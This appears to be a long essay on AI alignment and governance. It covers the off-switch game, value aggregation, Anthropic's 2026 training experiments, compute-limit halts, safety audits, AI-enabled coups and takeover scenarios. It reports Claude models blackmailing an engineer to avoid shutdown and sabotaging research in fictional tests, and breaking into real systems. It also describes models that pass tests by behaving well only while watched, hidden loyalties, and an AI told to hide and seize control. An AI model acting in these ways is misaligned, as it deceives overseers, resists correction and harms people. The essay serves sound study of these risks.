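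When the stakes are equal on both sides, a robot that favours the action should defer if it is more likely than the human to be wrong about it. If she errs one time in ten, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 90% confident. Real people may err less often on important decisions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes how a robot that is too certain about what an irrational person wants has less reason to let her switch it off.

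A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

### When does the loss of deference matter?

In the game, the robot defers to people because it is unsure what they want. Fully successful value learning would remove that uncertainty, and with it the robot's reason to defer. A machine that resists shutdown against its designers' intentions has gone rogue in Carlsmith's terms, even if it does so for their benefit.

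If the machine is right, the people it overrules get 10 instead of 9 by their own standards. If it is certain and wrong, they lose 10. With a machine that deferred, they would have lost only 1 on average, since they would have stopped it nine times out of ten. So people in this example should want the machine to defer unless they are more than 90% sure that it is right. They can't get that assurance from the machine's own confidence, because a machine that had learned the wrong values would disable its switch just as readily as one that had learned the right ones, and value learning alone offers no way to tell the two apart.

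The robot also needs more than knowledge of values. The +10 in the example is the value of an action, which depends on facts as well as on what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack a crucial fact and choose something she knows to be disastrous. A robot that allowed for this would still defer to a well-informed person. But it would have fewer reasons to defer as AI systems came to know more than people about nearly everything, and a robot that was overconfident about its facts wouldn't notice when it still should.

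Even an AI that knew people's values perfectly could have a reason to defer to them, because people may value having the final say. If being overruled is worth −2 to the human, acting is worth 8 and deferring 9, so a robot that knew her values exactly would not disable its off switch. How much protection this gives depends on how much people care about being in charge, compared with health, money and everything else the machine could offer them.

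### Whose values, and at what time?

The discussion so far has assumed a single human. Behaviour never reveals the scale of a person's reward function, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves all the person's choices unchanged. This is harmless when a machine serves one person, but it becomes a serious problem when the machine serves two.

Suppose the health service's model can fund either a clinic or more nurses. Ana prefers the clinic by 3 units and Ben prefers the nurses by 2, so the model adds up their values and funds the clinic. If it had doubled all of Ben's numbers, it would have funded the nurses. Ben's choices fit both scales equally well, because doubling his numbers doesn't change which options he prefers. So even a complete account of what each of them would choose doesn't determine how to weigh Ana's preferences against Ben's.

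The model could avoid the scale by counting votes, but votes may not produce an answer. Suppose a third patient, Cleo, prefers a scanner. Ana ranks the options clinic, nurses, scanner; Ben ranks them nurses, scanner, clinic; and Cleo ranks them scanner, clinic, nurses. Two of the three then prefer the clinic to the nurses, two prefer the nurses to the scanner, and two prefer the scanner to the clinic. Whatever the model chooses, a majority would prefer another option.

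Somebody first has to decide who counts. The candidates include children, foreigners, people not yet born, animals and perhaps AI systems. A vote can't settle this on its own, because somebody must already have decided who gets to vote.

Values also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which the order of the questions affected how people assessed their own values. A machine that learned Ana's values on Monday might find different ones on Friday, and might itself have caused the change. It could then satisfy people by shifting their values towards ones that are easier to satisfy. The health service's model might persuade patients that they had never really wanted treatment.

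Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a machine manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they choose very badly by their own reward functions. This would cover a machine that exploited the smoker's cravings, but it might not cover one that slowly changed what he wanted, since he would go on choosing well by his new values. A ban on changing anyone's values would be too strict, because good teachers and friends often change them. Many people in medieval Europe would have rejected homosexuality outright, but some might have accepted it after long reflection, and a machine could not have helped them reflect without influencing them.

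Some proposals therefore aim at what people would value if they knew more and had thought about it for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, called this humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". But people might reach different conclusions depending on what they read first and whom they talked to, and someone would have to decide which conclusions the AI should follow.

Even a single person may be unsure which moral view is right. Suppose she gives a 90% chance to the view that only people matter and 10% to a view on which insects matter too. The second view could hardly affect her decisions, or it could dominate them all because there are so many insects. Which happens depends on how she compares a unit of value in one view with a unit in the other. This is the same problem as Ana and Ben's, but within one person. One suggestion is a "moral parliament", in which representatives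 of several moral views bargain over what to do, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each view gets.

The off-switch game is also less reassuring here, because it assumes that the human knows whether the action is good. If she is as unsure as the machine about a deep moral question, her decision is little better than a coin toss, and the table shows that a machine does better to act than to defer to a random decision.

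### Could the AI do the philosophy?

A natural reply is that people don't need to answer these questions first. The designers would only have to get the starting point right, because an AI that really cared about what people value would try to answer the questions correctly. It would avoid irreversible steps, explain the alternatives, and help people think. It might also be much better at philosophy than they are.

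The starting point may not need to be very good. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger compared the extrapolated values of a median human with those of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. He thought the choice was close but would probably pick Claude. Others argue that it is a mistake to demand most of the value the future could contain, since an AI that did anything close to what people wanted could still produce an unimaginably good world.

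Carlsmith argued that solving alignment doesn't require a very sophisticated philosophical achievement. On his account, there are only facts about what a person would think after various imaginary processes of reflection, and the person has to choose now which of them to trust. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, is not reassured. He answered that Carlsmith's account is itself a theory of metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. If the theory is correct, it is a sophisticated achievement, and if it is wrong, the mistake could have serious consequences. Dai is very uncertain about metaethics and doesn't want humanity to "bet the universe" on any one theory of it.

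Carlsmith had also observed that people get along in daily life with hardly any idea of what their neighbours would value on reflection. Dai replied that this works because people rarely push each other into very unfamiliar circumstances, but a powerful AI could do that to everyone at once.

Letting AI do the philosophy has the same weakness as letting it do alignment research, which is that people may be unable to tell whether its work is right. The weakness is harder to fix in philosophy because nobody can run an experiment to test a moral theory, and philosophers have argued about the main candidates for centuries without agreeing. People would have to judge the AI's arguments by how convincing they are, and an AI that reasoned perfectly from subtly wrong normative assumptions could convince everyone.

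But I find it hard to see how people could avoid the problem by waiting. One participant in the discussion pointed out that anyone who uses an AI to make long-term plans has already chosen some way of interpreting what people want. The practical difference is whether people can revisit that choice. The reply on the AI's behalf is strongest if the AI starts with modest powers and people can still change their minds about it, and weakest if the AI has stopped deferring to them.

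### How well can developers instil values now?

Most current alignment work has a smaller goal, which is to train models to do tasks in ways that their users like. Companies can easily collect examples of good poems and working code, and customers will pay for a model that produces them. Examples of a just society are much harder to collect, and customers aren't asking for a model that would produce one. Christiano drew a related distinction between narrow value learning, which concerns people's short-term goals, and ambitious value learning, which concerns what they would want in the very long run. A model could fulfil every request politely and competently without caring about anything its users had not asked for.

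An AI can know what people value and still not act on it, as incidents in the summer of 2026 showed. Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, broke into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security, and partly to motivated reasoning by the models and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

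Anthropic does try to teach Claude something broader than tasks, and has written a constitution that sets out how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of training make these lessons carry over to new situations. The work started from a failure in which Claude 4 models, in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model, which had orders to serve American interests, wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and decided to go ahead. Its knowledge of what people would think of the plan didn't stop it.

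The researchers first gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. Its misbehaviour rate, averaged over three tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. They then rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate dropped to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

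They got the same result with examples that looked nothing like the tests. In these, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI faced the dilemma itself. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing it, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

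The model trained on advice also did best in a separate, broader audit. This is the most encouraging finding, because training a model on dilemmas similar to the tests can reduce the misbehavior that developers measure without removing its cause. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

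Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution directly, by training a model on invented documents about it and stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a similar experiment, the improvement survived further reinforcement learning. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had absorbed some of it and not just memorised it.

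A gap remained between what the models knew and what motivated them. Models, even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think". Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario if the AI wasn't called Claude. The model seems to have learned what a character called Claude values, and to play that character most of the time.

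Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models. They say that their methods can't replace well-designed rewards, and that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the experiments found that some training generalised well and some didn't, and developers can't yet reliably predict which training will. Lindsey also worries that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make it harder to tell whether a model behaves well for the reasons it was taught.

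This still falls short of learning what people value, because the constitution describes what one company wants its model to value. If the training worked perfectly, Anthropic would have solved the problem of motivation only for values it chose itself.

### The six test failures

These verdicts assume that a careful developer's AI knows and acts on what people value, where "people" means everyone its actions affect. They also assume that someone has found an acceptable way to weigh those people against each other. If the AI learned only its operator's values, the problem of harmful orders would remain unsolved.

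| Test failure | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | Removed | The server model wants what people want, so it has nothing to hide. It might still refuse to be switched off if it were sure that they were making a mistake. |
| Wrong target | Removed | The health service's model knows that shorter waiting lists are only useful if sick people get treated. |
| Harmful orders | Reduced | A military AI that cared about everyone would refuse to help with the coup. The general would look for one that cared only about him. |
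| A careless rival | Untouched | The rival's system has not learned anyone's values. |
| Gradual displacement | Reduced | The AIs would take account of people's wish to run their own affairs. They might also correctly conclude that many people would rather not bother. |
| Unnoticed errors | Untouched | The model that designs the safety test wants it to work and is wrong about whether it does. The surer it is, the less reason it has to let anyone overrule it. |

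## If governance succeeded but the technical problem stayed open, what would remain?

None of the four technical agendas solves the problem of the careless rival, because a safety method does nothing about a developer who doesn't use it. Governance could force that developer to stop or to take precautions, but people who work on governance have different goals. Some want to halt the development of the most advanced systems, and some want it to continue under enforced safety standards. Others care most about making anyone who directs powerful AI answer to the public for how they use it. Each of these goals could be achieved without the others. For example, a dictatorship could enforce a halt, and an accountable democracy could vote to speed up development.

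### What a halt would involve

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a halt that governments could verify. States would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that helps developers do more with less computation. They would also inspect each other. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous.

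The ban applies to training because a finished model is much harder to contain. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. A government also couldn't prove to its rivals that it had deleted a dangerous model, because training normally leaves many copies on many chips, and the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte each.

In Carlsmith's terms, people who halt in time avoid the alignment problem. They would still face it when the halt ended, and a halt based on a fixed compute limit could end without anyone deciding to end it.

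### How long would a compute limit last?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that training a system as capable as today's best takes an amount C0, and that this requirement halves every h years. After t years, the requirement is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h).

Suppose governments cap training runs at one hundredth of the compute now needed to train a system like today's best. If that requirement halves over each period of length h, developers can legally train such a system after h × log₂(100), or about 6.6h.

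Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that a unit of compute does about 2.5 times as much work each year as the year before, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The central figure makes h about nine months, so the cap would last about five years. This estimate is an imperfect fit for a training cap because it combines the compute needed to run models with the compute needed to train them. Barnett cites estimates for AI capabilities that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

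| Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time h | Time until the cap allows today's best capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 20 months | 11 years |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 4 years |
| 7.5-fold | 4 months | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 1.1 years |

The formula also assumes steady progress, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the move from an older design to the transformer. If progress comes in rare jumps, a cap could remain effective for years longer than estimated, or one discovery could make it ineffective. The gains were also much smaller for small training runs than for large ones, so a very low cap might lose its effect more slowly.

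Each further tenfold cut in the cap adds only 3.3h to its life, or about two and a half years on the central estimate. Slowing research is more effective, because doubling h doubles the life of any cap. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research for a halt to last more than a few months. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that cheaper hardware has the same effect as better algorithms, since both put a given capability within reach of more people. If a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, compute limits would probably stop working.

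Restrictions on researchers also wouldn't cover research that AI does. People could still use existing models during the halt, and some of those models may be able to improve algorithms. Tadepalli studies whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He finds that this requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and the amount of research it can do with each chip to grow fast enough. On his central estimates, both conditions hold, but the second holds only narrowly, because he estimates that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress accelerates only if that figure is above two.

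Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, which also determines how long a compute cap would last. If that rate is high, the cap erodes quickly and AI is more likely to speed up the erosion. However, his model leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments, some of which a halt would restrict.

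### What would the time be worth?

A halt gives researchers time to work on the alignment problem but no method for solving it. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance of solving it in any given year. They would then have a 21% chance of solving it during a halt of 2.3 years, 41% during one of five years, and 69% during one of eleven. If they have no promising approach, or nobody pays them to look for one, the chance is close to zero however long the halt lasts. The halt could also hinder them, because interpretability research sometimes leads to better model designs and a regulator might restrict it for that reason.

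Meanwhile, people would go without any benefits that better AI could have brought them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that slowing down can give people valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

Their discussion of medicine suggests that the harm from a delay depends on which other steps in developing a drug are slow. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. If trials are holding up new cures, a halt would delay few of them at first, especially as existing models could go on suggesting drugs to test. It would delay more if regulators found ways to make trials faster. Barnett also expects a halt to do more harm the longer governments wait to impose one, because people, businesses and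 armies will depend more on AI. If states did not trust the monitoring of each other's chips, they might have to switch data centres off, and people would lose the use of existing models too.

A halt could be worthwhile even without a plan for it. The years that people live through before a catastrophe are valuable in themselves. Governments can also lift an unnecessary halt, but they can't recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. Nobody knows in advance where the point of no return is, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early. For now, he proposes steps short of a halt, such as keeping track of chips and developing ways to monitor them, which he thinks would cost relatively little.

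This argument is weaker if a halt makes the problem worse. Chips would keep getting cheaper during the halt, so developers might make several years of progress at once when it ended.

No government enforces a halt of this kind. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. According to Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. A ban on traits targets danger more directly than a compute cap, which restricts large training runs whether or not they are dangerous. But inspectors can measure compute, whereas they would need a test for each trait.

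### A rule needs a test

Enforced safety standards depend on tests even more heavily, because development continues and the results determine which models people may use. Full success would mean that every developer obeys the rules, but how much safety this brings depends on what the tests measure.

Suppose regulators test 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, and ban every model that fails. If 95% of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones pass, the regulators approve 855 safe models and 5 dangerous ones, so about 0.6% of approved models are dangerous. Now suppose the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so that 95% of them pass too. The regulators then approve 95 dangerous models along with the 855 safe ones. Although they still enforce the ban perfectly, 10% of approved models are dangerous, the same share as before testing.

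A test can also fail when the system being tested isn't deceptive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It would have met a legal requirement for high accuracy in internal validation.

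Tests for catastrophic risks are probably less reliable than tests for sepsis tools, because there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against. Barnett notes that researchers have only begun to work out how AI could cause a catastrophe and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. This makes it hard to say what score should count as too dangerous.

Some useful rules don't require anyone to know a model's aims. For instance, an inspector can check that the model running a company's servers has no access to the backups. Such rules would make control a legal duty, but, like control itself, they would work only up to some level of model capability.

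### The rules of 2026

In practice, most of the commitments that American developers made in 2026 concern who checks their work. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

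1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, and there is no deadline for completing an audit. The companies promise only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet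 by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord applies only to the companies that signed it, and none of them is Chinese.

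Even a mandatory version of the accord would run into the problem with tests. An auditor can check whether a company monitors its models as promised. But the accord asks companies to monitor alignment, and if a company's measure of alignment is wrong, the auditor may confirm only that the company applied the measure correctly.

The European Union has gone further towards enforced standards. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). These powers can make a company take a failed test seriously, but they do not improve the test.

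Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The following month, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication. Evaluators with this much access are harder to mislead than auditors who see only what a company chooses to show them. They could discover that a company had ignored a warning, but they are no better placed than its own researchers to find a hidden aim in a model that no existing method can detect.

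### Accountable institutions and a system nobody understands

If instead accountable control fully succeeded, every powerful AI system would take its orders from people whom voters, courts or legislators could question and remove. A general could not use a military AI to seize power, because he could not direct it on his own authority.

Suppose a government wants AI to run the national electricity grid. It publishes its plan, and experts tell parliament that the model has passed every test, but that nobody can explain why it behaves well or rule out that it has aims of its own. Parliament weighs this against the blackouts the model would prevent and votes to go ahead. A court finds that everyone followed the law. Every institution has done its job, but a system that nobody understands now runs the country's power supply.

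Accountability mostly works by correcting mistakes. Voters can remove a government that wasted money, and its successor can spend more wisely. For this to work, people have to notice the mistake while they can still reverse it. If the grid model has hidden aims, people may notice only after they have lost control of it, and a new government would then be no better able to switch it off.

The public may also push for taking the risk. Barnett suggests that people could come to oppose restraint if AI contributes to medical breakthroughs, does dangerous work for them or becomes their companion. He also expects strong incentives to build models that can automate AI research, and the danger of these models may be less obvious than that of models that can cause harm directly. Even a well-informed public could decide that the benefits were worth the risk.

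People at least need to know what their government is deciding. The US government reviews frontier systems under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of June 2026, and it keeps the process confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Publication would let outsiders look for gaps in the review. That accountability would be useful even if nobody yet knows how to close the gaps.

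### Who controls the enforcers?

Strong enforcement can concentrate power. Barnett's halt would give officials authority over the world's large clusters of AI chips and over what researchers may study. He suggests governments could keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He also thinks that in extreme cases states might have to use military force against a country that broke the agreement. An agency with such powers would be well placed to build the forbidden systems for itself.

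Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They want governments to meet a higher standard of justification when they act before anyone has shown harm, restrict companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They expect controls on dangerous models to tighten over time. A government might begin with voluntary testing, then require licences, and then restrict models that anyone can download. The next powerful technology would prompt similar demands, so the government's new powers could become permanent.

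They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption. The government imposed export controls, proposed giving itself a way into all private communications, and started a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. This case supports their worry about overreach, though it also shows that a government can give such powers up. It is a weaker guide to AI because the feared harm was not irreversible.

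Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that enforcement would work. Countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because they require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI, since the basic techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. Barnett thinks there is a bottleneck for now, because a few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips.

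The compute calculation explains some of this disagreement. Chips are a bottleneck as long as training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of them. On Tadepalli's central estimate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in about five years, which would loosen the bottleneck. The two sides are also trying to prevent different things. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly worry about misuse of abilities that some models already have and others will soon copy. Barnett wants to stop anyone from creating a much more dangerous system, which would leave rivals with nothing to copy.

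### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The early internet allowed new kinds of attack, including worms that caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically, and fixing problems faster, while governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, freely available tools have found flaws on a scale no person can match, and they became important to defence because defenders could use them too.

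They would apply the same approach to biological weapons. An attacker who gets instructions from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make each of these harder to get, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model the attacker used, and also if the attacker used no AI.

Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a range of defences in which resilience is central and alignment is only one part. The erosion of compute limits supports this approach. If the main defence is a limit on who can build dangerous models, one breakthrough in training could defeat it and leave a society that relied on it unprepared. People could also use the time a halt provides to build resilience, even if alignment researchers make no progress.

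Resilience would not be easy to achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition to the internet was painful and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Resilience also requires legislators, agencies and companies to work together for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing this well. They think this is one reason restrictions on a few AI companies look so attractive.

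Resilience is most convincing as a defence against misuse and accidents, where other people control some of the steps between a model and the harm. How well it would work against a superintelligence that had escaped human control depends on whether those steps would still slow it down. Kapoor and colleagues think organisations and institutions will limit how quickly AI can change the world. They also report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in a test of open-ended research. Their result is useful evidence about the agents of 2026, but they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Better defences for hospitals and laboratories may not stop a system that can find weaknesses nobody has thought of.

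### The six test failures

These verdicts treat each kind of governance success separately and assume that the technical problem stays open.

| Test failure | Enforced halt | Enforced standards | Accountable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | Reduced. Nobody builds a more capable server model while the halt lasts, but existing models stay in use. | Reduced. Rules can keep the model away from the backups, but it passes every test of its behaviour. | Untouched. The people in charge answer to the public and don't know what the model wants. |
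| Wrong target | Untouched. An existing model can obstruct referrals. | Reduced. Regulators can require the health service to measure patients' health, if they foresee the problem. | Reduced. Patients can complain and get the target changed, after some have gone without treatment. |
| Harmful orders | Reduced. The general has to make do with a weaker AI. | Untouched. A reliable military AI can pass its safety tests and still obey him. | Removed. The general can't give the order on his own authority, though a lawful government could still give a cruel one. |
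| A careless rival | Removed for as long as the halt holds. | Reduced. The rival has to pass the same tests, which may miss the danger. | Untouched. The rival may answer to a public that wants it to win. |
| Gradual displacement | Reduced. Institutions can still hand decisions to existing AIs, but not to better ones. | Untouched. Each system meets the standard, and no standard covers their combined effect. | Reduced. People keep the power to take decisions back, but may not use it. |
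| Unnoticed errors | Reduced. Nobody builds a successor that exceeds the limit. | Untouched. The faulty safety test may become the one that the law requires. | Untouched. The institution that approves the successor relies on the same faulty test. |

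## If every technical agenda succeeded, what could still go badly?

Rules alone leave regulators relying on tests that a dangerous model can pass. If researchers finished the technical work, any developer could build an AI that reliably does what its operator intends. The developer could also read the AI's goals, judge its work correctly and confine it if necessary. Only developers who didn't use these methods would still risk losing control.

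Even a developer able to build an AI that cares about everyone it affects would have to choose to build it. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that any method that can aim an AI at the flourishing of all sapient life can aim it at anything else, so some person or group will have to pick the goal. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, expects them to pick obedience. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he argues that an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values, and easier to correct. People who run AI projects also tend to like power and to prefer their own values to everybody's average, so even a weak technical case for obedience would give them an excuse to choose it.

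### Seizing power without followers

Governments depend on soldiers and police, any of whom can ignore an order. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a government can't do too much harm to its soldiers and police, or to the communities they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Obedient AIs that replaced them would not ignore orders, overthrow the government or let others overthrow it.

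*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how this change could lead to a coup. Once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group that controls the systems no longer needs many people to cooperate. A head of state or a chief executive might openly build a workforce of AIs loyal only to them. Someone who trains the systems might give them a loyalty that stays hidden until the systems run something important. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons and hack their opponents.

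Full interpretability would let an inspector find a secret loyalty in an AI system. It would also let whoever planted the loyalty confirm that it had taken hold, and that person may control whether inspectors get access to the system. If the loyalty were open, an inspection would reveal nothing new about it.

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train systems to refuse to help with coups, and to share access to the strongest capabilities so that no small group monopolizes them. A refusal rule is awkward for any army. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) leaves open whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can permit the disobedience that human soldiers are capable of. If a system may refuse its commander, somebody has to decide when refusal is right, and a general planning a coup will try to make that decision himself.

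Obedient systems could also help someone who wants to kill many people rather than rule them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that deliberate misuse depends on alignment, because nobody can carry out a plan with a system that ignores instructions. If developers fail to align a very powerful AI, it may take over, and if they succeed, people may use it to cause a catastrophe. They call this a dilemma but conclude that it is a trade-off that depends on the alignment method. They think some methods could in principle reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques plausibly do increase it. They therefore also want safeguards that are hard to bypass, control methods and, especially, good governance.

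Such safeguards protect people only while the operator can't remove them. A commenter on Herd's post observed that anyone can strip the values out of an openly available model without making it much less capable, and that the stripped model just follows orders.

### Self-improving systems in many hands

Potential victims would have obedient AIs too, which might deter an attacker. Herd doubts that this would work for long. His argument runs as follows:

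1. Several groups build AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves.
2. No group stops the others. That would take what Herd calls a pivotal act, such as sabotaging every rival project by hacking and then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not dare to try.
3. More groups acquire such systems.
4. Somebody tells an AI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, become more intelligent and take over before anyone else does.

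Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. All the players would be better off if nobody attacked, but the first to attack probably wins, and the others get no second round in which to punish the attacker.

The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many actors hold such a system. For example, if each holder independently had a 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of t peaceful years with n holders would be 0.99^(nt).

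| Holders | Chance of one peaceful year | Chance of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 61% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.004% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and Herd acknowledges that the world has survived that stand-off so far. One commenter replied that more nuclear states might make war less likely, because an aggressor has to fear all the others at once. If so, the 1% would shrink as holders were added, and the table would overstate the risk. But deterrence requires the others to notice the preparations or survive the attack, and Herd describes an attacker that hides until it can win.

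Another commenter found a contradiction in the argument. For the first attack to win, the attacker must be able to stop new rivals from building AI, but that would be a pivotal act, which the argument says is too hard. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult. Because it would be bloody, decent people might put it off until the available weapons were even worse, and the worst person with a system might be the one to carry it out. This reply saves the argument but shifts its emphasis from the existence of many systems being fatal in itself to cautious holders waiting too long.

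A third objection came from a reader who accepted that attackers have a large advantage over defenders in biotechnology but saw little reason to expect the same everywhere. Herd thinks that explosions are easier to set off by surprise than to stop, and that a superintelligence would find much better options.

After the discussion, Herd added his conclusions to the post, which had assumed that the technical problem was solved. None of the suggested solutions seemed workable to him, but he thought people could survive if only a handful of such systems existed and a few governments controlled them. He thought even that would not last indefinitely unless the AIs found ways to coordinate that no human had thought of. He now hoped that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would see the danger themselves and declare a global moratorium on further development. They would share the benefits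 widely to win over other governments, and have their AI enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. Then they would use it to solve value alignment and hand over to an AI that acts on good values of its own, before somebody ruthless took charge.

Limiting such systems to a few governments also makes a coup easier, but sharing them widely to prevent one adds players to Herd's game. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, illustrates both dangers in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. If everybody woke up a thousand times smarter tomorrow, he argues, many people would immediately exploit flaws in laws and customs that nobody is clever enough to use today, though society might adapt its norms if the change came smoothly enough. If only Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter, power would be extremely concentrated.

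### When institutions stop needing people

One commenter on Herd's post thought war less likely than a peaceful loss of control, in which people hand more and more over to AIs until most of the important players are AIs. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen even if every AI did what it was told.

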